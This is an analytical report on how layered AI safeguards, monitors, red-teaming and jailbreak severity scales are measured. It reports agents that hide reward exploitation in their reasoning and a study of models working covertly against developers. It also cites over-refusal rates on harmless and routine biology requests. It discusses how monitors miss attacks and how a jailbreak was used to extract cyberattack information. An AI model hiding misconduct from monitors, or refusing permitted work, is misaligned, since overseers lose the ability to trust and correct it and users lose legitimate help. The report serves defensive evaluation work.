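Developers stack safeguards, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this strategy, known as defence in depth, as a way to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures. How much it helps depends on whether the layers miss the same cases, and a team can't learn that by testing each layer separately.

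### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose a service has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Either can block a conversation, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if the reply classifier misses 60% of the conversations that the prompt classifier missed, 6% get past both.

joint miss rate = miss rate of layer A × share of A's misses that layer B also misses

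The last term is B's conditional miss rate. Here is the same example with 1,000 harmful test conversations.

| | Reply classifier catches | Reply classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier catches | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Prompt classifier misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Adding the reply classifier still cuts the harm that gets through by 40%, so it may be well worth using. A team that multiplied the two miss rates would have expected a 90% reduction.

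Two classifiers can miss many of the same conversations because some are hard for both. Suppose 10% of harmful conversations are disguised, and each classifier misses 77.5% of those but only 2.5% of the plain ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, about 6% of harmful conversations get past both. If attackers switched entirely to disguised requests, that share would rise to 60%.

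Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate in terms of the correlation ρ between the layers' misses:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates. Independence means ρ = 0, and the example above has a ρ of about 0.56.

### How much real layers overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The safeguards were a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. They were tested on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

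| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

About half of the actions that one judge missed also got past the other judge. The rules were slightly less accurate than a second judge but worked much better in combination with the first.

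A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to a group of layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but three judges working together had already caught every additional harmful action it caught. A crude blocklist missed 85.7% of the harmful actions but still caught two or three that the judges had missed.

These results somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because developers had tuned them on one part of the test set and patched them after seeing failures in another. The rules missed 52.9% of cases in the part held back from the developers. The rules and judges overlapped considerably more on a separate set from a third party, where every layer missed most cases. Also, nobody in the study was trying to evade the layers, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

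Yang's conclusions also depended on how to count cases where a layer refers an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Counting these referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions. A team should count a referral as a catch only if somebody will review the case in time.

### Measuring the conditional rate

A team has to run both layers on the same harmful cases to fill in all four cells of the table. In a live system, the reply classifier never runs on conversations that the prompt classifier has blocked. In a test environment, the team can avoid this problem by having both layers record their verdicts without acting on them.

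The harmful cases have to come from a source other than the layers under test. If the team collects them from the prompt classifier's flags, that classifier will seem to miss nothing. The test set also has to be large, because a layer's conditional miss rate is measured only on the cases that the other layer missed. If one layer misses 10% of 200 harmful cases, that leaves 20 cases for measuring the other. If the other layer misses 12 of those, its conditional miss rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

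Past failures can provide test cases that existing safeguards missed. OpenAI tested a new monitor by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had caused problems, and Anthropic took the same approach after its cybersecurity incidents. Such tests probably overstate how much a monitor would add against new kinds of failure.

Even a correct joint miss rate applies only to fixed cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that researchers often confuse:

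- Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each layer, using a different prompt for each?
- Does one prompt get past both layers?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the complete system?

The formula above applies only to the second question. Even if the answer to the first is yes for every request, the layers can still work well together, because a prompt tailored to one layer may fail against the next.

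Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open models. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, estimates based on the separate layers understated how often attacks beat the complete system. They also understated wrongful refusals: the estimated refusal rate on harmless test prompts was 60%, but the complete system refused 83%. Both models are small and weakly protected, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial products.

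The study couldn't show that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so even two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards succeeded on many of the same requests (a correlation of 0.62). No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. A team that finds two safeguards failing together should therefore check whether those requests were just easier to get answered before it blames the design.

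### Cascades

In the example so far, either classifier can block a conversation. In a cascade, a screen that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a check that uses more, which decides whether to block them. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, which used a layer requiring little computation to discard most of the picture.

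A cascade blocks a conversation only if both stages flag it. With the counts in the table above, the two classifiers would catch 860 of 1,000 harmful conversations as a cascade, compared with 940 if either could block. But a cascade raises fewer false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and their mistakes are independent, a service with 10 million conversations a day would wrongly block about 1,000 of them with a cascade, compared with about 199,000 if either could block.

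Correlation therefore has opposite effects in the two designs. If the classifiers' misses were independent, the cascade would catch only 81% of harmful conversations, because each classifier would miss some that the other caught. A cascade can't catch more harmful conversations than its first stage passes on, whatever the correlation.

When a cheap screen forwards only the most suspicious cases to a more expensive model, this cascade can miss many attacks that the expensive model would catch alone. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests such systems on web traffic. The expensive model alone caught 99% of one type of attack held out of training. When the screen forwarded 20% of traffic, the cascade caught 19% of those attacks with a simple text model as the screen and 79% with a better one. A screen made of fixed rules did well on all the held-out types (at least 89%), but the cascade using it caught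 73% of recent attacks, compared with 98% for the expensive model alone. It caught 29% of one kind of recent attack, because the rules gave most of those requests a score of zero.

Running the more expensive model on 10 million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. Sending it only a fifth of the traffic would save roughly $75,000, before subtracting the cost of the screen. For a service that attackers target regularly, that is a small saving in return for missing a quarter of recent attacks.

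*StepShield* (2026) reports a similar saving for monitors of AI agents. A rule-based screen settled 74.2% of the agents' steps without calling a language model, which cut the cost by the same share. The screen settles a step when its confidence is high, but it can still be wrong, so the team also needs to check a sample of those steps.

Combined performance also depends on which cases the screen forwards. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) forwards the cases whose scores are closest to the median, on the view that these are the most uncertain. But if only 1 in 100,000 of a service's conversations is harmful, nearly all of those near the median will be ordinary, and the service would do better to forward the ones with the highest scores.

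A team can estimate what its screen misses by sending a random sample of the cases that passed to later checks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI does this with 5% of the agent activity that passes its initial screen. At that rate, each problem found in the sample represents about 20 in all the activity that passed. The estimate still leaves out anything the later checks can't recognise.

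### How quickly a system responds

Blocking a reply prevents harm, but log reviews and bans only limit it. Their value therefore depends on how long it takes to detect a problem, act on it, and repair the weakness that allowed it.

Suppose a fraud group gets 20 usable scam messages a day from a chatbot. The developer takes 12 days to notice and 2 more to ban the accounts, so the group gets 280 messages. Halving the time to act would prevent 20 of these messages, while halving the time to detect would prevent 120. If the developer bans the accounts but doesn't fix the weakness, the group can open new accounts and continue. Speed hardly matters for some harms, such as giving someone working instructions for a weapon, because they still have the instructions after their account is banned.

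In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing in its own research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. In a live incident in September, monitors flagged a breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

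*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes another system, Control Room, that cuts off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The 35 seconds begin only when that instruction arrives, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, and under the August targets an hour could pass before then. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but in that case this would shorten the whole response by only about 1%. OpenAI hasn't published how many false alerts have stopped legitimate jobs.

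Average response times can mislead because they include only the problems that somebody found. Suppose a team takes an hour to find each of nine problems and eleven months to find a tenth, about as long as the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers lasted. The average time to detect is about 800 hours, but it would be one hour if the team had never found the tenth problem. Publishing the median and longest times, along with how each problem was found, makes this limitation harder to overlook.

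### Messages and accounts

The share of harmful messages a classifier catches can be very different from the share of abusers it catches. Suppose 10 crude abusers send 100 harmful messages each and 90 careful abusers send one each, and the classifier catches 99% of the crude abusers' messages and 10% of the careful abusers' messages.

| | Harmful | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,090 | 999 | 92% |
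| Accounts with at least one message caught | 100 | 19 | 19% |

The classifier catches nearly all the harmful messages but misses most of the people who send them. The reverse can also happen. If a classifier catches only half of all harmful messages and its flags are independent, someone who sends five of them still has a 97% chance of being flagged at least once.

One flag is weak grounds for a ban. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 18% of innocent users who send 200 messages a month would get at least one flag. Requiring three flags would cut that to about 0.1%, but the abuser who sends five messages would then be caught only half the time. An abuser who keeps going would get an average of three harmful replies before the ban, instead of one. Innocent users' flags aren't independent either, since a security professional's ordinary work may trigger the classifier repeatedly.

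Companies therefore look at more than the number of flags. According to SC Media, OpenAI considers severity, repeat behaviour and legal obligations when deciding how to act against an account. A useful account-level metric is the number of harmful replies an abuser gets before the developer stops them. Another is the share of banned people who return, though a developer can count only those it recognises.

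### Better detection doesn't always mean less harm

A safeguard can detect a problem correctly without changing what happens next. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's next action. They compared an agent working without predictions, one that could ask for a prediction and ignore it, and one that had to revise any action the guardrail rejected.

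The researchers tested four models as agents in two simulated environments, one with office-style digital tasks and one with household tasks. The table shows the results for the digital tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to its permissions and rules, and the completion score measures how much of the task it finished. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional | Safety, mandatory | Completion, no predictions | Completion, mandatory |
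|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional predictions lowered the safety score for two agents and raised it for two others. Agents changed their next action after receiving a prediction 88% to 95% of the time, but unsafe behaviour became safe in only 0% to 20% of cases. Mandatory checks raised the safety score for every agent, but used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as working without predictions.

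Mandatory checks worked less well in the household tasks. The share of attempts confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Qwen's safety score without predictions was 76.8 in the main comparison, but 78.8 and 77.4 in two other sets of runs. Changes of about two points therefore mean little, but the gains of 8 points for Qwen and 10 for GLM are harder to attribute to chance.

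Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models on the predictions alone. Some had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. Several were noticeably worse at spotting risks beyond the next action.

In another test, the researchers replaced the guardrail's explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. The researchers think this suggests that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions. But the test kept the guardrail's original verdict on whether an action was risky, so it shows only that the agent didn't need the explanation to score well on safety.

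Reversing the guardrail's verdicts gave Qwen its highest reported safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule. A developer who compared guardrails only by safety score would have picked the one with the reversed verdicts.

### How reliance on each layer shifts before release

A combination of safeguards that is adequate during training may not be after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company shifts its reliance among safeguards as a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

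| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | More reliance on the model's alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment and system-level controls become increasingly important |

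During training, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model to behave as intended, so it restricts what the model can reach. It now believes frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the isolation. Employees, however, need a model that can do useful work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language news report, internal models can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. Most of the isolation that protected training is therefore gone once employees use the model.

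A safety review has to approve each move to the next stage. The review can't simply reuse the previous stage's joint miss rate, because the layers and the opportunities for harm have both changed. Response times don't carry over either. Control Room covers research systems, while OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents doesn't routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, as NDTV Profit reports.

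Alignment and monitoring can also fail together. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. A badly aligned model may therefore be the hardest to monitor. To avoid teaching models to hide misconduct, OpenAI doesn't lower the reward when a monitor flags the model.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess OpenAI's alignment and monitoring during its largest training run of this kind, and that Apollo Research will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model working covertly against its developers.

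### GovAI's proposals and the trouble with one score

Companies also need a way to compare complete systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) made no claim about the best combination of safeguards against biological misuse, because researchers were still studying how to measure the safeguards' resilience. GovAI now makes seven recommendations for a common standard.

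GovAI wants companies to report false positive rates and results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk. It also wants them to report how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. Companies would report on every major deployment configuration, since the same model may have different safeguards in a consumer app and on a cloud platform. Trusted-access programmes would let vetted researchers do legitimate work, with extra oversight if the company relaxes the model's restrictions for them.

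GovAI also wants requirements to rise as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier, and wants companies to report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The release of Claude Fable 5 shows why an agreed procedure would help. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials who feared that people could get around the model's safeguards improvised and raised their concerns informally.

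GovAI's most ambitious idea is to combine results from the whole system, including access controls and monitoring after release, into composite "safeguard levels". A level would indicate whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of threat actor. Regulators and customers could use this more easily than a long list of error rates, but GovAI has only sketched how to combine the results.

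A system's overall score can depend heavily on how the scores for its parts are combined. Suppose an evaluator scores four parts of a system from 0 to 100 and averages them. A system that scores 80 on every part gets 80, and so does one that scores 95 on three parts and 35 on access control, even though attackers can concentrate on the weak part. Using the lowest score instead would reveal the weakness, but a company could then improve every other part without raising its overall score.

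Neither method accounts for overlap in what the layers miss. Two systems whose layers each miss 10% of harmful requests would get the same score, even if one system lets through 1% and the other 6%. An evaluator has to test the layers together to tell the two systems apart. A single level could also hide large differences in how often legitimate requests are refused. Wintermute and colleagues found refusal rates from 7% to 74% on routine biology tasks. If companies publish a level for each deployment, they should also publish the joint miss rate, the false positive rate and the date of the last test next to it.

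## How do safeguard metrics become an estimate of risk?

A joint miss rate is the share of harmful requests that get past every layer. How much harm follows depends on who made those requests, what they gained from the answers and how severe the result could be. Suppose 100 misses each help a different novice and raise that person's chance of carrying out an attack from 0.1% to 1%. Together they add 0.9 expected attacks. One more miss raises a skilled group's chance from 30% to 40%, adding only 0.1 expected attacks. But if the skilled group's attack would do 20 times as much damage as a novice's, that one miss adds more than twice as much expected harm as the other 100 combined.

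Most company policies on AI and cyberattacks focus on novice attackers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although the Forum thinks these groups may be able to do the most harm.

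The policies also mostly set limits on a model's capabilities rather than on the likely harm. The Frontier Model Forum says a limit on risk would be more direct but is hard to apply reliably, because future risks are complex and uncertain. Several policies refer instead to "significant" or "material" help for an attacker, and each company must judge what counts as significant.

A developer that can connect its test results to a level of risk can set thresholds on those results and make transparent decisions about release, as *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) explains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, written in 2025 by researchers from AISI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations, sets out a way to estimate risk directly.

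### Measuring an attacker's effort

The paper describes an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if someone works on it for more than two weeks.

Experts first write a representative set of the harmful requests such a person would need to make. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). An effort curve then plots how many requests each red-teamer has had answered against the time they have spent. The safeguards are weak if a red-teamer gets 50 answers in three hours, and much stronger if the same person gets only two in a month.

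The developer wants this test to overstate the risk slightly, so it gives the red team several advantages. It hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them more when they succeed, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

The developer tests bans separately, because banning red-teamers during the main test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to replace the account to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the red team can't use. For example, a red-teamer who gets ten answers in 20 hours but would have lost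 three accounts, each taking 8 hours to replace, scores 44 hours.

The developer then merges the curves into one and extrapolates it. The researchers recommend continuous testing partly because this extrapolation is so difficult.

### From delay to extra harm

The effort curve shows how much safeguards slow an attacker down. To turn that delay into a risk estimate, the paper uses what it calls an uplift model. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long attackers are willing to spend, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success causes. The risk and the uplift are then:

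risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

uplift = risk with the protected model − risk without the model

The average covers attackers who are willing to spend different amounts of time. Safeguards lower it by making attackers spend longer to reach the same chance of success:

chance with the protected model after (working time + evasion time) = chance with the unprotected model after working time

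Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day. With an unprotected model, the work takes 30 days and ends with a 2% chance of success. If the effort curve shows that getting 60 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 70 days to reach the same 2% chance. Many people who would have spent 30 days on the project won't be willing to spend that long.

The published equations need two corrections. The formula for risk without the model uses the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently through a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for attackers with no model. The equation for delay has no lower limit, so it can give an attacker who spends 40 of 70 days fighting safeguards a lower chance of success than one who spends all 70 days working with other tools. Real attackers could give up on the model and use those tools, so a developer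 shouldn't let the estimated chance fall below the chance without the model.

### The claims, and acting before the threshold

The safety case has one main claim, that the model doesn't increase a given class of risk above a stated threshold. Three other claims support it:

- The only way the model could push the risk above the threshold is by helping novices along one particular route.
- The risk along that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its own policies.
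- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Most of the argument concerns the second claim, which depends on three policies. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, the red team keeps working and is allowed to search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, as attackers would. If the estimate is heading towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, so that it acts before the risk gets too high.

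Responding after safeguards fail can work because attempts take time. The researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk crossed the threshold three months later because attackers still had to finish their projects, so responding within one month was fast enough. But a developer that needs a month for the fix has only two months to notice the problem, and the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers lasted eleven months. The researchers also call the one-month period arbitrary and accept that it would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

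### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a single figure in place of the curves. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year at some kind of attack, and that 0.5% succeed without the model but 2% would succeed with an unprotected model. Safeguards deny useful help to 80% of the attackers, who then have the same 0.5% chance as without the model, while the other 20% get the model's full help.

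| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes a year | Increase over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 × 0.5% | 1.0 | none |
| Unprotected model | 200 × 2% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Protected model | 160 × 0.5% + 40 × 2% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The safeguards remove 80% of the increase, but there are still 60% more successful attacks than if the developer had released nothing. Someone who saw only the fall from 4.0 to 1.6 might think the model had made people safer.

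Confirming the estimate from experience after release would take a long time. If successes are rare and independent, the probability of a year with none is about 37% when the expected number per year is 1.0 and about 20% when it is 1.6. A first year with no successes would therefore be only weak evidence that the model had added no risk.

### How much the answer depends on guesses

Suppose the developer's threshold is one extra successful attack a year. The estimate of 0.6 is below that, but it depends on the 2% success rate for attackers with an unprotected model. The developer can't measure this rate directly, since that would mean helping real attackers and counting the results. The next table varies only this rate.

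| Success rate with an unprotected model | Expected successes with safeguards | Increase over no model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.2 | Below the threshold |
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.6 | Below the threshold |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.0 | At the threshold |
| 5% | 2.8 | 1.8 | Above the threshold |

If one expert says 2% and another says 4%, they disagree about whether the developer can release the model, and better red-teaming wouldn't settle it. The paper's argument relies heavily on such judgements. It offers only "expert assessment" as evidence that the test requests are representative, that the inputs to the uplift model are cautious, and that the simulation covers the worst case.

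The risk model could also underestimate the harm because it assumes the same number of attempts with and without the AI model. A capable AI model might lead more people to try. If attempts rose from 200 to 300 after release, the expected number of successes would be 2.4 (300 × 0.8%), an increase of 1.4 instead of 0.6.

The estimate of damage is probably even less certain, because rare catastrophes can account for most of it. Suppose 99 in 100 successful attacks cause $10 million of damage and the other causes $100 billion. The average is then about $1 billion, and 99% of it comes from the catastrophe. With 0.6 extra successes a year, the extra expected damage is about $600 million a year. If only 1 success in 1,000 were catastrophic, the extra expected damage would be about $66 million a year. A record of 50 attacks without a catastrophe would be compatible with either assumption, so the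 developer has little basis for choosing between two estimates that differ ninefold.

A precise estimate can hide the uncertainty in its inputs. The estimate of 0.6 additional successes a year is the product of three numbers: the attempts, the share of attackers who get help, and the increase in their chance of success. Suppose experts know each number only to within a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of nearly seven either way, so the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 4.0 additional successes a year.

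The researchers concede much of this, describing their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs and some false assumptions. They reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that developers can choose cautious values wherever they are unsure. Developers should also be wary of any safety case that depends heavily on the model's details.

Cautious choices can inflate the estimate too much because their effects multiply. Doubling all three inputs in the example raises the estimate eightfold, to 4.8 extra successes a year, which is more than the original estimate of 3.0 for a model with no safeguards. The researchers warn that evaluations this cautious could be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

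The method is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a model is below a fixed threshold. In the simplified example, denying help to 90% of attackers instead of 80% halves the added risk, whatever the number of attempts, the success rates or the damage. A developer could rely on that comparison even if its experts disagreed about those other figures. The uplift model can also show the value of protection outside the company. If power companies fixed their weak points and halved the damage from a successful attack, the added risk would also halve.

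### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An uplift model estimates the risk of a whole deployment. When someone reports a single jailbreak, the developer has to decide much faster how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes what happened after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. According to CNAS, the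 government had never used these export-control powers this way before.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the technique an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", in contrast to universal ones. The officials' information could be right, and so could Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same flaws, because information can be useful for an attack and still be easy to get elsewhere. How serious the jailbreak was depended on how much it added to what attackers could already do.

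The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic said the incident showed that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). The company began developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Two severity scales

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, and their four axes match closely. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the Forum's framework to CVSS, the standard severity rating for software security flaws.

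| Question | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of target or task does the jailbreak work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can an attacker find it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
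| Overall rating | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

On Anthropic's scale, a capability gain of 4, the highest score, means that the jailbreak produces work at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, and that misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to find the parts that work. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the four scores are added to give a provisional level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

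Capability gain and ease of weaponization refer to different skills. A jailbreak would score high on gain but low on ease if its output would impress a security expert and only a specialist in language models could operate it.

Reviewers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer couldn't fix the jailbreak quickly. This rule prevents a company from lowering a bad result after the scoring, though the company could still choose low scores on the four axes.

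The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. Gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak that gets a 3 for gain makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. To get a 3 for scope, a jailbreak must work in at least two unrelated categories of attack without being redesigned. A jailbreak that anyone can look up and use gets a 3 for discovery, while one that requires special access or a large budget gets a 0. A jailbreak with an overall rating of 0 may still be harmful, but companies should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

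Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then.

Adding scores is consistent with the uplift model, which multiplies its inputs, if each extra point stands for the same multiple of risk. If every point means three times the risk, for example, two more points mean nine times. This works only if a point is worth the same on every axis, and it's unclear why one point of discoverability should equal one point of capability gain. On the Forum's axes, a powerful jailbreak that only a well-funded expert could find and use (3, 3, 0, 0) has the same total as a modest one that many people could use (1, 1, 2, 2). The Forum partly addresses this by letting capability gain set both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

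Neither scale includes a measure of what the jailbroken model is connected to. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, as well as the technique. The same jailbreak could be a minor problem in a chatbot but a serious one in an agent that can read a company's customer records.

Anthropic also has a stake in how these scales work. If its account of the June jailbreak is correct, the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and get the lowest rating on the company's own scale. This is a reason to have someone other than the affected developer do the scoring. It doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, is helping to develop the scale.

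### A baseline that moves

Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high score for capability gain. If someone jailbreaks a model to find the same flaw today, the model does the same thing but the gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

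0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak out of 10 based on how many companies' models it works on, how many subjects it covers and how faithfully the model answers. It doesn't compare the model's help with what other tools offer, so a jailbreak's score stays the same even when attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

When a team has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, it makes sense to compare each one with the alternatives attackers already have. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so blocking the jailbreak in one model would prevent little harm unless the model worked better than the service. Blocking it could also hinder people who defend websites.

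But a lower score can mean the world has become safer or more dangerous. Log4Shell's score falls because defenders can now find the flaw and repair it. A jailbreak's score would also fall if another company released a poorly protected model that gave attackers the same help.

In the worked example, suppose such a rival model lets anyone succeed 1.5% of the time. Without the first developer's model, there would be 3.0 expected successes a year (200 × 1.5%). With it, there would be 3.2 (160 × 1.5% + 40 × 2%), because the 160 attackers it turns away would use the rival model and the other 40 would succeed 2% of the time. The first developer's uplift would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, while total expected successes would double from 1.6 to 3.2.

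Now suppose two companies both release unprotected models that raise the success rate to 2%. Withdrawing either model alone would change nothing, since attackers would use the other one, so each has an uplift of zero by this measure. Together they have raised the expected number of successes from 1.0 to 4.0.

Grok 4.5 is a real example of a rival model that attackers could use instead. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for it cheaply, and its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), warns that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. This comparison can show whether a company has improved, but not whether attackers have an easier option elsewhere.

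The industry hasn't settled on a baseline for measuring uplift. In its cyber risk policy, Amazon measures uplift beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide, while the 2025 safety case compares the world with and without the developer's own model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common practice.

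A company could report two figures. The first would compare the model with the alternatives available today, which is useful for deciding what to fix. The second would compare it with a fixed baseline, such as the tools attackers had in January 2023, before the current models existed. In the example with the rival model, the developer would report an increase of 0.2 over today's alternatives and 2.2 over the original 1.0. The second figure includes harm that the rival caused, so it would be unfair to blame the developer for all of it. But if every company published only the first, total risk could keep growing without appearing in anyone's report.

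## How can the hazards of a new technology be found when no checklist covers them?

An uplift model covers only the routes to harm that its builders have listed. When a company launches a new kind of product, its lists may leave out the routes that matter most. A checklist from earlier launches is the easiest place to start, but its usefulness is limited.

### What checklists do well

Much of the evidence on checklists comes from surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared patients in eight hospitals around the world before and after staff adopted a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) made the same comparison across 101 hospitals, which adopted checklists between 2008 and 2010 in response to the province's plan for public reporting of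 checklist use.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
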